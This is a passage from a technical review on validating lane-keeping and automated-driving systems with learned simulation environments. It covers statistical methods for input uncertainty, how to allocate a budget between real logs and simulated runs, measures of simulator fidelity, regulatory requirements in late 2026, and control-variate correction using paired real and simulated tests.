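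Both versions multiply the cost of simulation by B. Two shortcuts reduce it:

- *Reweighting* keeps the original simulated runs and gives each one a new weight, equal to its probability under the refitted model divided by its probability under the original. Huang and colleagues used this to avoid any additional runs.
- *A metamodel* is a cheap formula that predicts the simulation's result from the model's parameters. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) fits such a formula to simulations at selected parameter values, then evaluates the bootstrap samples with it. The final interval also allows for errors in the formula.

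Neither reweighting nor a metamodel suits a learned driving environment well. In a closed-loop run, the weight is a product of one ratio for every predicted step. If a refitted model's predictions differ from the original's by 0.1 standard deviations at each of 90 steps, 10,000 reweighted runs give about as much information as 4,100 unweighted ones. If they differ by 0.3 standard deviations, that falls to about three, because a few enormous weights decide the result. A metamodel works when there are few parameters, but the layer sizes that Shin and colleagues list imply nearly 300,000 network weights. The engineer would usually have to retrain the network and simulate again for each resample.

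### Ensembles and Bayesian models

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately on the same problem. In the simplest kind, every network is trained on the same logs but starts from different random weights. The engineer then runs the controller in each network and compares the satisfaction probabilities. If one network predicts that the car returns from 40 mm and another predicts that it leaves the lane, the logs do not determine what happens at 40 mm.

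Agreement among the members of such an ensemble is weak evidence because they were all trained on the same drives. In the lane example, every member would estimate a mean of 25.6 mm, so the ensemble would show no uncertainty. Training each member on a different resample of the logs adds the missing variation and makes the ensemble a small bootstrap. With only one log, the members can differ only because of randomness in training.

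Results from separate members should stay separate. If five members have failure rates of 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 10%, the average is 2%, which could be mistaken for a moderate risk in an ordinary car. But the five results differ on whether the car has a serious problem, and more logs might resolve that difference.

A *Bayesian* analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what the engineer considers plausible before seeing the logs. The engineer uses the logs to update the prior to a posterior, then repeatedly draws a set of parameters from the posterior and simulates with it. Song and colleagues note that the posterior is valid for any quantity of data, whereas the bootstrap's justification depends on a large sample. The posterior's validity still depends on the prior and the form of the model.

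With a prior in which all means are equally plausible, the five peaks give a 95% range of 16.8 to 34.4 mm for the mean. The table compares the resulting failure rates with those from the other methods, with the standard deviation still assumed known at 10 mm. The one-log column shows the rates if the single log had peaked at 25.6 mm.

| Method | Five logs | One log |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated runs, no refitting | 0.68% to 0.79% | 0.68% to 0.79% |
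| Bootstrap over whole logs | 0.15% to 2.9% | 0.7%, with no range |
| Bayesian, all means equally plausible | 0.05% to 5.9% | Almost 0% to 32% |

Only the Bayesian range widens as much as it should when four of the five logs are removed. A range from nearly 0% to 32% is useless for approving a car, but it fairly describes what one drive can establish without other knowledge.

A more informative prior would narrow the range, but with so few logs it would strongly influence the answer. Suppose the engineer uses earlier cars to set a prior for the mean, centered at 35 mm with a standard deviation of 5 mm. This prior has as much weight as four logs. Combined with one log at 25.6 mm, it gives an estimate of 33.1 mm, much closer to the prior mean than to the logged value. This approach makes sense if the earlier cars are comparable, and the engineer can check how much the estimate depends on the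 prior by repeating the analysis with a different one.

A reasonable prior is hard to choose for a neural network with hundreds of thousands of weights, and computing the exact posterior is impractical. Approximate methods exist, but their intervals need checking on problems with known answers. One alternative is to put the prior on a few quantities the engineer understands, such as the grip on a given day or the steering delay, and let the network learn the rest.

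All of these methods estimate how much the result might change with other logs of the same kind. A miscalibrated sensor that affected every drive would also affect every refit, so detecting it requires comparison with separate real-world evidence.

### When counting real runs is better than learning a model

If an engineer can make many real runs, there is little reason to fit a model before estimating a pass rate. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) compared two approaches on systems with known probabilities. One was to fit a Markov chain, a model with a finite list of states and a probability for each move between them, to sampled runs and use a model checker to calculate the probability of meeting the requirement. The other was to count how many sampled runs met it.

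Given equal time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, counting was significantly more accurate than learning. Learning worked well for systems with few states, such as random chains with eight, but could be far off for larger ones. For a protocol that elects a leader among several computers, the real probability of success jumped as the number of permitted rounds increased, and the learned model smoothed out this jump, which counting reproduced. Neither method was effective when the required event was very rare, and learning gave a probability of zero because the event never appeared in the data.

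Engineers testing a car, by contrast, can't get many more real runs from another half hour of computing. Wang and colleagues studied a similar case, a real water-purification plant that nobody could restart thousands of times. They learned models of three sensors from one long recording and tested them on readings from another day. On average, the models gave each observed reading a probability above 0.97. This is encouraging for prediction, but nobody knew the plant's true probability of satisfying a requirement, so a verdict based on the models could not be checked against it.

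A model built from a few field logs can do better than direct counting on those logs only if it adds information they lack. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) shows this for the probability that a system fails before it returns to its starting state. If an engineer estimates each transition in a Markov chain by its frequency in the recorded runs, the chain's failure probability is exactly the share of recorded runs that failed. The chain can combine the first half of one run with the second half of another, but on average these combinations fail exactly as often as the original runs. Bazille and colleagues emphasise that learning the model therefore needs no more data than direct counting, but the same result implies that it also needs no less.

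ENVI's potential advantage comes from its assumptions. A neural network treats 20 mm and 21 mm as similar, so it can use what happened at one distance to predict what happens at the other. Assuming a normal distribution in the lane example has a similar effect. With five logs, an engineer who counts failures has a standard error of 6.7 points and will usually see no failures. Fitting a normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation reduces the standard error to roughly 4 points if the peaks are normal. The gain is worthwhile, but five logs are too few to check that the peaks are normal.

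Bazille and colleagues also showed that small errors in transition probabilities can produce a large error in the verdict. Suppose a car has drifted towards the edge of its lane, and at each step it has a 0.1% chance of crossing the line, a 0.1% chance of returning to the centre, and a 99.8% chance of staying where it is. It eventually crosses in half of all runs. If a learned model instead has a 0.02% chance of crossing and a 0.18% chance of returning, both probabilities are wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the car crosses in only 10% of the model's runs.

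Their bound on the error accounts for this. The error in the probability of eventually reaching a given state is less than ℓη/c. Here η is the largest total error in the transition probabilities out of any one state, and c is the smallest probability, over all undecided states, of reaching a decided state within ℓ steps. In the lane-edge example, η is 0.0016 and, with ℓ = 1, c is 0.002, so the bound is 80 percentage points, while the actual error is 40. A system that stays near failure for a long time has a small c, so its transition probabilities must be much more accurate.

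A stronger goal is to learn one model that is accurate for every requirement in a standard formal language, including requirements the engineer has not yet thought of. Bazille and colleagues achieved this for one such language, computation tree logic, provided that the engineer knows in advance which transitions are possible. Otherwise, a transition that never appeared in the logs gets a probability of zero, and the model may exclude failures that can happen. In four of their five small test systems, the stronger guarantee required about 4 to 7 times as many observations as a guarantee for a single requirement. The fifth system included a very rare state and required far more. Bazille and colleagues also proved that no finite set of runs can provide such a guarantee for every requirement in linear temporal logic, another common language.

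These guarantees apply to systems with a finite number of states. The largest one that Bazille and colleagues learned for all requirements had 200 states. The guarantees do not apply to a neural network that predicts a continuous distance from ten previous readings. No comparable formula gives the number of field logs that ENVI needs to reach a stated accuracy.

### Dividing a budget between logs and runs

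*Data-driven Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (2017) considers engineers who want to pick the best of several designs and must split a budget T between n field logs, which cost c_D each, and N simulated runs, which cost c_S each. They must keep enough of the budget for simulation, but if they spend too little on field logs, they are left with uncertainty that more simulated runs cannot reduce.

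For estimating a single failure rate, the calculation is short. If the variance is A/n from the logs and C/N from the simulated runs, it is smallest when

N/n = √(C·c_D / (A·c_S)).

In the lane example, C/A is about 7.6. If a real drive costs as much as 100,000 simulated runs, the formula gives about 870 simulated runs per log. With a budget equal to the cost of 20 real drives, the possible divisions include these:

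| Field logs | Simulated runs | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 100,000 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1,500,000 | 2.4 points |

The 19 logs need only about 17,000 simulated runs, so even the first row includes more simulation than necessary. The square root in the formula explains why. If simulation became 100 times cheaper, the best number of runs per log would rise only tenfold, and the share of the budget spent on simulation would fall. *Ranking and Selection with Simultaneous Input Data Collection* (2025) presents a method that ignores simulation error when choosing which data to collect, because real data usually cost far more than simulation.

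Leftover computing time is better spent refitting the model than simulating more runs from a single fit. With 19 logs, the sampling error matches the input uncertainty at about 145 simulated runs. Making 200 bootstrap refits with 400 runs each would take 80,000 runs, and sampling noise would widen the interval by about 17%. With 1,500 runs per refit, the widening would be about 5%. Training 200 networks also takes time, which may matter more than the time needed for the simulated runs.

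Drives on the same day add less information than drives on different days because they share the weather and the state of the tyres. If the correlation between same-day drives is 0.5, ten drives in one day are worth only 1.8 independent drives, while ten drives on ten different days are worth ten. If setting up each day is expensive, two or three drives a day may be a sensible compromise. *Joint Resource Allocation for Input Data Collection and Simulation* (Xu, Glynn and Zheng, 2020) includes correlated data in its analysis of how to divide resources between logs and runs.

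Data also help most where the verdict is sensitive to them. Song and colleagues point out that an input with no effect on the result adds no uncertainty, however few data support it, while an input with a strong effect can account for most of the uncertainty. If changing the model's behaviour between 35 and 50 mm alters the failure rate far more than changing it near the centre, the next drives should start off-centre, under safe conditions, instead of repeating smooth driving in the middle of the lane. Those drives would train the response model, but the simulated runs would still need starting conditions typical of ordinary driving.

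The engineer can adjust the division of the budget as the work proceeds. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) presents a procedure for spending the budget in batches, updating the models and recalculating the best division after each batch. An engineer testing a lane-keeping system could begin with five logs, fit the model and estimate the ratio γ from bootstrap refits. A γ well above 1 would mean that the next part of the budget should go to drives. If the engineer also plans to stop as soon as the interval clears the required level, the analysis must account for the repeated checks, as in any other sequential test.

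Sometimes no more drives are possible, because the test track has closed or the prototype no longer exists. According to *Introductory Tutorial* (2024), the remaining question is how few simulated runs would make the inference as precise as the data allow. In the lane example, with five logs, 4,000 simulated runs bring the combined standard error within 1% of the lowest value any number of runs could reach.

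## Whether the simulated environment is faithful enough for the verdict

Refitting the environment model to resampled logs shows how much the verdict depends on which drives the engineer recorded. It can't show whether the model matches reality, because every refit uses the same kind of logs and the same form of model. To check that, the engineer needs real runs that weren't used in the fitting and has to decide what to compare. *Fidelity* is how closely the simulated environment matches the real one in the respects that affect the verdict. A model can have low fidelity even if its trajectories look right.

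### Similar trajectories, different verdicts

Suppose a vehicle must stay within 25 cm of the lane centre, and its largest distance from the centre in each run varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The table shows two invented controllers, each with a simulator that reproduces this spread but has the wrong average.

| Controller | Average peak, real | Average peak, simulated | Pass rate, real | Pass rate, simulated |
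|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives close to the limit | 24 cm | 23 cm | 84% | 98% |
| Stays well inside it | 12 cm | 17 cm | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An engineer who ranked the two simulators by trajectory error would trust the wrong one. The first is only 1 cm off but misses most of the failures, while the second is 5 cm off and gives the right verdict.

A simulation error of a few centimetres can change the verdict. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a full-size Lincoln running the open-source Apollo driving software on a Californian test track and in a simulated copy of the track. The car turned right while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. In one track run the smallest distance was 2.44 metres, so the car failed by 6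 cm. If a simulator had overstated this distance by 7 cm, or about 3%, it would have reported a pass.

The researchers also simulated four of the track runs again, using the recorded pedestrian timing. After dynamic time warping, the simulated and real paths were 0.9 to 1.4 metres apart on average. They also used the *Skorokhod metric*, which measures the worst deviation in position or timing. If that deviation is small enough, a requirement that holds with some margin in simulation must also hold in reality. The measured deviations were between 5 and 11 (in metres or seconds), far too large to give any guarantee for a 2.5-metre limit.

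### False confidence and false alarms

*False confidence* is a pass in simulation but a failure in reality, and a *false alarm* is the reverse. Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 versions of the pedestrian scenario, chose seven, and ran them on a track 23 times in total.

| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in simulation | 14 | 1 (false confidence) |
| Unsafe in simulation | 3 (false alarms) | 5 |

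The rate of false confidence can be measured in two ways. Of the 15 runs that simulation predicted to be safe, one (7%) was unsafe on the track. Of the six runs that were unsafe on the track, simulation missed one (17%). The first figure matters to someone relying on a simulated pass, and the second to someone asking what share of real failures simulation would miss. Both figures are imprecise. Even if the 15 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first would be 0.2% to 32%.

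In the case that produced the false confidence, the smallest distance in simulation was 5.85 metres. Two track runs agreed well with this, at 5.73 and 6.36 metres, but the third came in at 1.94 metres. The third run does not prove that the simulator was wrong, because if one real run in three violates the limit, a single run in a perfect simulator has a two-in-three chance of missing the problem. To separate bad luck from model error, an engineer has to repeat the test both in simulation and on the track and compare the pass rates.

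False confidence is usually the more dangerous error because it can put an unsafe car on the road. Engineers can reduce this error by adding a safety margin in simulation, such as requiring the simulated car to stay within 23 cm when the real limit is 25 cm. The margin will cause more false alarms, so Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting the rates of both errors.

### What 235 studies measured

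In an October 2026 mapping of 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that the studies used four main kinds of measure.

| Kind of measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception, such as how often the software detects an object | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

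Only eight studies reported how often a system passed or failed, or how often a human had to take over. This is partly because 89 of the studies did not test a driving function, so they had no verdict to compare.

Few studies combined these measures. Sixty-one used at least two of the four kinds, nine used at least three, and three used all four. A study needs several kinds to trace how a simulator's fault affects the verdict. For example, a camera image that is too sharp may lead the software to detect a lane marking earlier, which may change the steering and turn a failure into a pass. But a large error in the image may also leave the steering unchanged, and a small timing error can reverse a result near a braking threshold. A study can use several measures without tracing a fault through to the verdict, and the mapping could not determine how many studies had traced one.

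Most of the studies (179) tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Even an improved simulator may have enough error left to change the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues found no method that gives a general confidence score for simulated results. They also separate three things that engineers may call confidence: the precision of an estimate of real performance, the probability that simulation and reality give the same verdict, and the quality of the evaluation process. These can differ, since a thorough process can still produce an imprecise estimate.

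They suggest that a verdict may have to remain unresolved when plausible errors in the simulator could reverse it. For example, if the requirement is a 95% pass rate and the simulated rate is 96%, a model error of two percentage points could mean the true rate is only 94%. The engineer needs real runs to find out whether an error of two points is realistic.

### What ten real runs can detect

Engineers often check a simulator by making a few more real runs and testing whether they could have come from the simulated distribution. The *two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* is a standard way to do this. For a requirement on the largest distance from the lane centre, the test's statistic, D, is the largest difference between the real and simulated pass rates over all the limits the engineer might have set.

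With ten real runs and a very large number of simulated ones, the test rejects a match at the usual 5% level only if D reaches about 0.41, which means the simulated and observed pass rates differ by about 41 percentage points at some limit. With ten real and ten simulated runs, D has to reach 0.7.

In the lane example from the discussion of input uncertainty, real peaks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 mm and a standard deviation of 10 mm, and the limit is 50 mm. The last column gives the error in the simulated mean, in millimetres, that would make the true difference equal to the test's threshold.

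| Real runs | D needed to reject | Equivalent error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 11 mm |
| 50 | 0.19 | 5 mm |
| 100 | 0.13 | 3 mm |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 1 mm |

Suppose the simulated mean is 25 mm, which is 5 mm too low. The simulated failure rate is then 0.6%, while the real rate is 2.3%, so the simulation misses almost three-quarters of the failures. The test with ten real runs would detect this error only about 27% of the time. In the other 73% of cases, the engineer might report "no significant difference" between simulation and reality.

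The test is even worse at detecting errors in the tail of the distribution, where the failures are. Suppose a simulator is correct for 95% of runs but turns the worst 5% into ordinary ones. Ten real runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst kind. If one does appear, it changes the observed shares by only 0.1, so the test is barely more likely to reject this simulator than a perfect one.

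Checking the tail works better. If the simulator is right, there is only a 1% chance that any of ten real runs will go beyond the distance that 99.9% of simulated runs stay within, so a single real run that far out is good evidence against the simulator. But finding no such run proves little. The engineer also has to choose the 99.9% level before looking at the real runs.

Each comparison in the 2024 robot experiments used ten real runs. Ten runs are enough to expose a badly wrong environment model, but too few to show that a model predicts the pass rate to within a few percentage points.

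### A controller that leaves the recorded states

Even a large validation set can show that the simulator is faithful only under the conditions it covers, and many of those conditions depend on the controller. An aggressive lane-keeping controller may often take the car to distances from the lane center that rarely appear in a gentler controller's logs.

Suppose the model's one-step prediction is wrong by 0.1 mm on average within 20 mm of the centre, where data are plentiful, and by 3 mm beyond that. If the old controller spends 1% of its time outside that zone, the average error is 0.13 mm. If the new controller spends 30% of its time outside it, the same model's average error is 0.97 mm, more than seven times as large. Validation with the old controller would not reveal this increase.

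Because the new controller may also steer differently in familiar positions, the engineer has to compare combinations of states and actions, not positions alone.

As a precaution, engineers can measure how far the new controller's simulated runs stray from the recorded combinations and distrust the results when the distance is large. This measure can miss the most dangerous case, in which the model wrongly predicts that a hard correction brings the car smoothly back to the centre. The simulated car then stays among familiar states while the real one would leave them. A few short real drives with the new controller provide a check that does not depend on the model.

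The same question arises whenever the engineer retrains the controller, replaces a sensor or updates the simulator. Some of the old evidence will still apply, but Lambertenghi and colleagues leave identifying which parts to future research.

### Is validating the simulator as hard as validating the car?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned this dependence on the controller into a general objection. They argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that showing a simulator faithfully represents reality is as hard as validating the driving policy, the part of the controller that decides what the car should do.

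Their argument starts with a policy π that has accident probability p in reality and p̂ in the simulator. Suppose an engineer has somehow shown that the two differ by less than one in a billion. The engineer then replaces π with a new policy, π′, which has a one in 100 million probability of doing something strange that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not model how people react to that action, because π never took it and so the validation never tested it. The simulated accident rate of π′ could then be wrong by ten times the tolerance, even though the simulator was excellent for π.

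The numbers come from the safety level that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will demand, one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Simulation could supply those miles, but the argument implies that each new policy would need new real-world evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were promoting an alternative, a set of formal rules for the policy that make it possible to prove that the car will not cause an accident, but their example with π and π′ is still sound.

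How much a simulator's omissions matter depends on the requirement being verified. If the requirement is that 95% of runs stay within the lane limit, an unmodelled event with a probability of one in 100 million has no practical effect, and the simulator only has to be accurate to about a percentage point. Omissions become a serious problem when the tolerable failure rate is as small as the probability of the omitted events.

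Whether the simulation is faithful enough also depends on what the environment contains. The example relies on other drivers reacting to something new. Tyres and road respond to a given steering angle in the same way whichever software chose it, so a model that is accurate for every state and action within some range is accurate for every controller that stays in that range. For a car alone on a test track, the model therefore only has to cover the range. In traffic, the range includes human behaviour, and nobody can list all the odd manoeuvres that a future controller might make.

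Real driving has the same weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that changing one line of planning code would mean driving the 30 billion miles again, because the change might have introduced a new failure. The comparison does little to help an engineer who needs to approve the new version.

Finally, a simulator can help even if it isn't accurate enough to approve anything. Only 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases in the Lincoln study were unsafe. If the same share of track runs were unsafe, eight runs of randomly chosen cases would have a 15% chance of including at least one failure. Eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation produced five failures. About 25 track runs took eight people a full day, including setup, so simulation was useful for choosing which cases to test on the track. But this doesn't justify using simulation to show that failures are absent, which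 is the harder task and the one the objection is about.

### Bounding the difference in every state

The reply about tyres and road suggests a direct approach, which is to bound the model's error for every state and action, whichever controller is driving. A *simulation-gap function* does this. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, compare a simple mathematical model f with a more realistic system f̂. For each component i of the state, such as position or speed, they look for a function γᵢ such that

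|f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u) for every state x and action u.

They find it in four steps:

1. Choose enough sample states that every possible state is within a distance ε of one of them.
2. From each sample state, apply every action for one time step in both systems and record the difference.
3. Fit the lowest function of a chosen form that is nowhere below the recorded differences.
4. Add Lε to cover the states between the samples.

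The constant L is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how quickly a quantity can change. Here it is the sum of two such limits, one for the difference between the two systems and one for the fitted function.

In a lane-keeping example with invented numbers, an engineer samples distances 2 mm apart, so ε is 1 mm. The largest recorded difference is 0.3 mm, and the difference can change by at most 0.1 mm for each millimetre of distance, so a constant bound of 0.4 mm covers every state. If the controller's corrections shrink any error to three-quarters of its size at each step, the errors over a whole run add up to at most 0.4/(1 − 0.75) = 1.6 mm. Any simulated run that stays within 48.4 mm would therefore stay within 50 mm in the more realistic system, given the same start and no randomness. This guarantee about the verdict also applies to a new controller if its corrections shrink errors at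 least as much.

The guarantee depends on L, which nobody knows exactly for a system without a known formula, so researchers estimate it from the same kind of samples. If the road has a pothole between two sample points, both the recorded differences and the estimate of L can miss it. The method also requires accurate measurements of the whole state and the ability to start the system in each sample state.

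Denser sampling gives tighter bounds. For a simulated pendulum, Sangeerth and colleagues reduced the sample spacing ε from 0.011 to 0.0022, and the largest value of the bound on angular velocity fell from 0.20 to 0.06. With two state variables, a fivefold reduction in spacing requires about 25 times as many samples, and the finest version took 1.9 hours of computing. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces the chosen form of γ with a neural network, which can fit more complicated differences. For a small wheeled robot, collecting the data and fitting the network took about a day and a half.

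Both versions assumed that the same state and action always lead to the same next state. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller designed by the 2024 method on a robot that violates this assumption. In 1,000 runs from one starting point, random variation led to 44 collisions. Their new method bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the *average* next state, which they estimated from 1,000 repeats for each sampled state and action. A controller designed with this bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same point, so by the zero-failure calculation, its collision rate from there is probably below 0.3%.

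The formal guarantee is weaker than the test result because it covers only the average trajectory, which meets the requirement with a probability of 95.95%. The average can meet the requirement even if every individual run violates it. For example, if half of all runs swing 30 cm to the left and half swing 30 cm to the right, the average trajectory follows the lane centre exactly, but every run breaks a 25 cm limit.

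The bound is also loose. In the paper's robot example, the robot can move at most 0.01 units per time step in the mathematical model, while the bound on its position error is about 0.11. A bound that wide would leave most verdicts about a narrow lane undecided.

The data requirements are a greater obstacle for field work. Covering the robot's positions and headings at the stated density would take at least 4.9 million sample states. Repeating each of 441 actions 1,000 times in every state would take more than two trillion simulated steps. That is hard to reconcile with the reported 8.7 hours of data collection, unless the researchers used a shortcut such as treating every spot on a flat floor as equivalent. ENVI's input is a window of ten distances and ten steering angles, and a grid with only ten values for each of those 20 numbers would have 10²⁰ points.

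In all three papers, the "real" system was a simulator, either Gazebo or PyBullet. The results therefore bound the gap between a simple model and a more detailed one, but not the gap between the detailed model and a physical robot. The 2026 paper leaves measurement against real-world data to future work. An engineer could not start a real car thousands of times from every position, speed and heading, so measuring that gap would need a method that uses only the states the car happens to visit.

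### What the rules ask for in late 2026

Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence for automated driving, provided the manufacturer shows it is credible. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026, and the current consolidated text dates from 24 March.

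The EU rules include a credibility assessment for manufacturers that use a *virtual toolchain*, the set of models and programs that produce the simulated tests. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes requirements for the team's experience, the supporting proofs and the traceability of the documentation. It presents the regulation as a useful baseline, but one that is general, qualitative and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour.

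The paper also compares the EU rules with four other credibility frameworks and finds that all five are designed for a single simulation model. But a car maker usually connects separate models of the sensors, the vehicle and the traffic, and the combination can be inaccurate even when each part has been assessed as good, because errors can reinforce one another. ENVI avoids some of this problem by fitting the whole environment as a single function, but that makes it harder to find which part is wrong.

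The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Because countries belong to different treaties, the rules come in two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations received the draft from the treaty's committee on 28 July (United Nations, 2026), and countries have six months from the official notice to object.

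The new rules require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). They combine virtual, track and real-world tests with a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A June 2026 proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For an environment model built from a few logs, they would have to state which controllers, speeds and distances from the lane centre the logs covered.

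The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group. The co-chair's March 2026 remarks appear in a meeting report reproduced with GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. That guidance, which includes frameworks for simulation credibility, was still a draft, to be refined before a September session.

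Earlier UN guidelines are more specific about the evidence. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also combines a check of the simulation model with physical verification tests. Its procedure allows the simulated car to perceive its surroundings perfectly, so a good simulation result is no evidence that the cameras and software would recognise a real obstacle.

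A lane-keeping system whose driver remains responsible falls under a different United Nations regulation, on driver control assistance systems, which has its own annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. A UN working group is also considering whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's unresolved issues include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins. Until regulators settle these, a manufacturer has to propose its own limit on how far simulation may differ from reality, and defend it with real tests.

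## Correcting simulated results with a small set of paired real tests

An engineer can run the same scenarios in real tests and in simulation, compare the results to see how far off the simulator is on average, and correct for that error.

A *paired test* is a scenario run both in reality and in simulation, and m is the number of paired tests. For lane keeping, a scenario might specify the stretch of road, the speed and the car's starting distance from the lane centre. Suppose an engineer simulates 2,000 scenarios, then runs 20 others both in reality and in simulation.

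| Runs | Average of the largest distances from the lane centre |
|---|---|
| 2,000 scenarios, simulated | 25.0 mm |
| 20 paired scenarios, real | 31.0 mm |
| 20 paired scenarios, simulated | 26.5 mm |

In the pairs, the real distances exceed the simulated ones by 4.5 mm on average, so the corrected estimate is 25.0 + 4.5 = 29.5 mm. The engineer can also reach this figure from the 20 real drives, which averaged 31.0 mm. In simulation, those scenarios averaged 1.5 mm above the overall simulated mean, so the engineer subtracts 1.5 mm from the real average to get 29.5 mm. This adjustment can make the corrected estimate more precise than the real average alone, because it removes some of the chance error from which scenarios the engineer happened to test.

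A constant simulator error does not affect the result. If the simulator understated every distance by another 10 mm, both simulated averages would fall by 10 mm and the estimate would still be 29.5 mm.

### The estimator and its variance

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied this idea to autonomous vehicles and robots. They used *control variates*, an established technique for making an average more precise with the help of a correlated quantity. Let F be the real score of a scenario, G its simulated score, and G′ the simulated score of one of N further scenarios. The estimate of the real mean is

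μ̂ = (1/m) Σ(Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/N) ΣβG′ⱼ.

The weight β sets how much the simulated results affect the estimate. The lane example used β = 1, while setting β to 0 leaves the simulator out. For any β fixed in advance, the two simulated terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the simulator is.

The pairs and the further scenarios are independent, so their variances add:

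Var(μ̂) = Var(F)/m − 2β·Cov(F, G)/m + β²·Var(G)·(1/m + 1/N).

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best weight,

β* = N/(N + m) · Cov(F, G)/Var(G).

Substituting this weight, and writing ρ for the correlation between F and G, gives

Var(μ̂) = (1/m)(1 − ρ²N/(N + m))Var(F).

The average of m real tests alone has variance Var(F)/m. The m pairs are therefore worth m/(1 − ρ²N/(N + m)) real tests. With 20 pairs, the formula gives these equivalents:

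| Correlation ρ | N = 200 | N = 2,000 | Unlimited N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 36 | 39 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 76 | 101 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 183 | 676 | 1,005 |

At ρ = 0.3, extra simulation helps very little, so the engineer needs a better simulator or more real tests. At ρ = 0.99, the number of simulated scenarios is the main limit.

The weight β matters most when the correlation is low. If real and simulated scores have the same spread and ρ = 0.3, setting β = 1 makes 20 pairs worth only 14 real tests, so the engineer would do better to use the 20 real tests alone.

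### Why a perfect model can have a low correlation

The correlation between simulated and real scores depends on the simulator and on how much scenarios differ from one another. Two real runs of the same scenario also differ by chance, which no simulator can predict. Suppose half of the variance in the largest distance comes from the scenario and half from chance. Then even a perfect environment model, run once per scenario, produces scores that have a correlation of only 0.5 with the real ones, and 20 pairs give as much information as 27 real tests alone.

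Averaging many simulated runs of each scenario removes the chance variation from the simulated results. The correlation rises to √0.5 ≈ 0.71, and the 20 pairs are equivalent to about 40 real tests. Shin and colleagues built randomness into their most accurate ENVI models, so averaging would help engineers who use them. Luo and colleagues assumed one simulated run per scenario and left the best use of repeated runs to future work.

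If every run starts the same way on the same road, the results vary only by chance. The correlation between simulated and real results is then zero, so pairing them doesn't help, even with a perfect model.

### Results from driving and from a walking robot

The driving experiment in *Sim2Val* used real logs and a simulator that reconstructs logged scenes, with the same driving policy in both. To estimate the mean distance to the nearest other vehicle at intersections, Luo and colleagues used 138 paired events and 781 simulated-only events. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the variance of the estimated mean fell by 82.9%. Matching that precision with real tests alone would have taken 807 samples. Even a perfect correlation would have given only the precision of 919 real samples, the total number of events, so any large further gain would have required more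 simulated intersections. On curved roads, with 75 pairs and 423 simulated-only events, the variance fell by 69.5%.

The correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real nearest distances partly reflects how much intersections differ, so it does not show that the simulator can replace road tests. The published variance implies that the nearest distance had a standard deviation of about 12 metres, assuming the figures are in metres. With that spread, predictions based on the simulated distance would typically miss the real one by about 1.2 metres. An error of this size has little effect on an average over many intersections, but it could make a near miss at any one of them look like a comfortable pass.

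The method helped much less with a four-legged robot that had to follow a commanded velocity for two seconds. Luo and colleagues ran 200 paired tests and 400 further simulations, and scored each by its average tracking error. The correlation between real and simulated scores was only 0.07, so the variance of the estimate fell by only about 0.3%.

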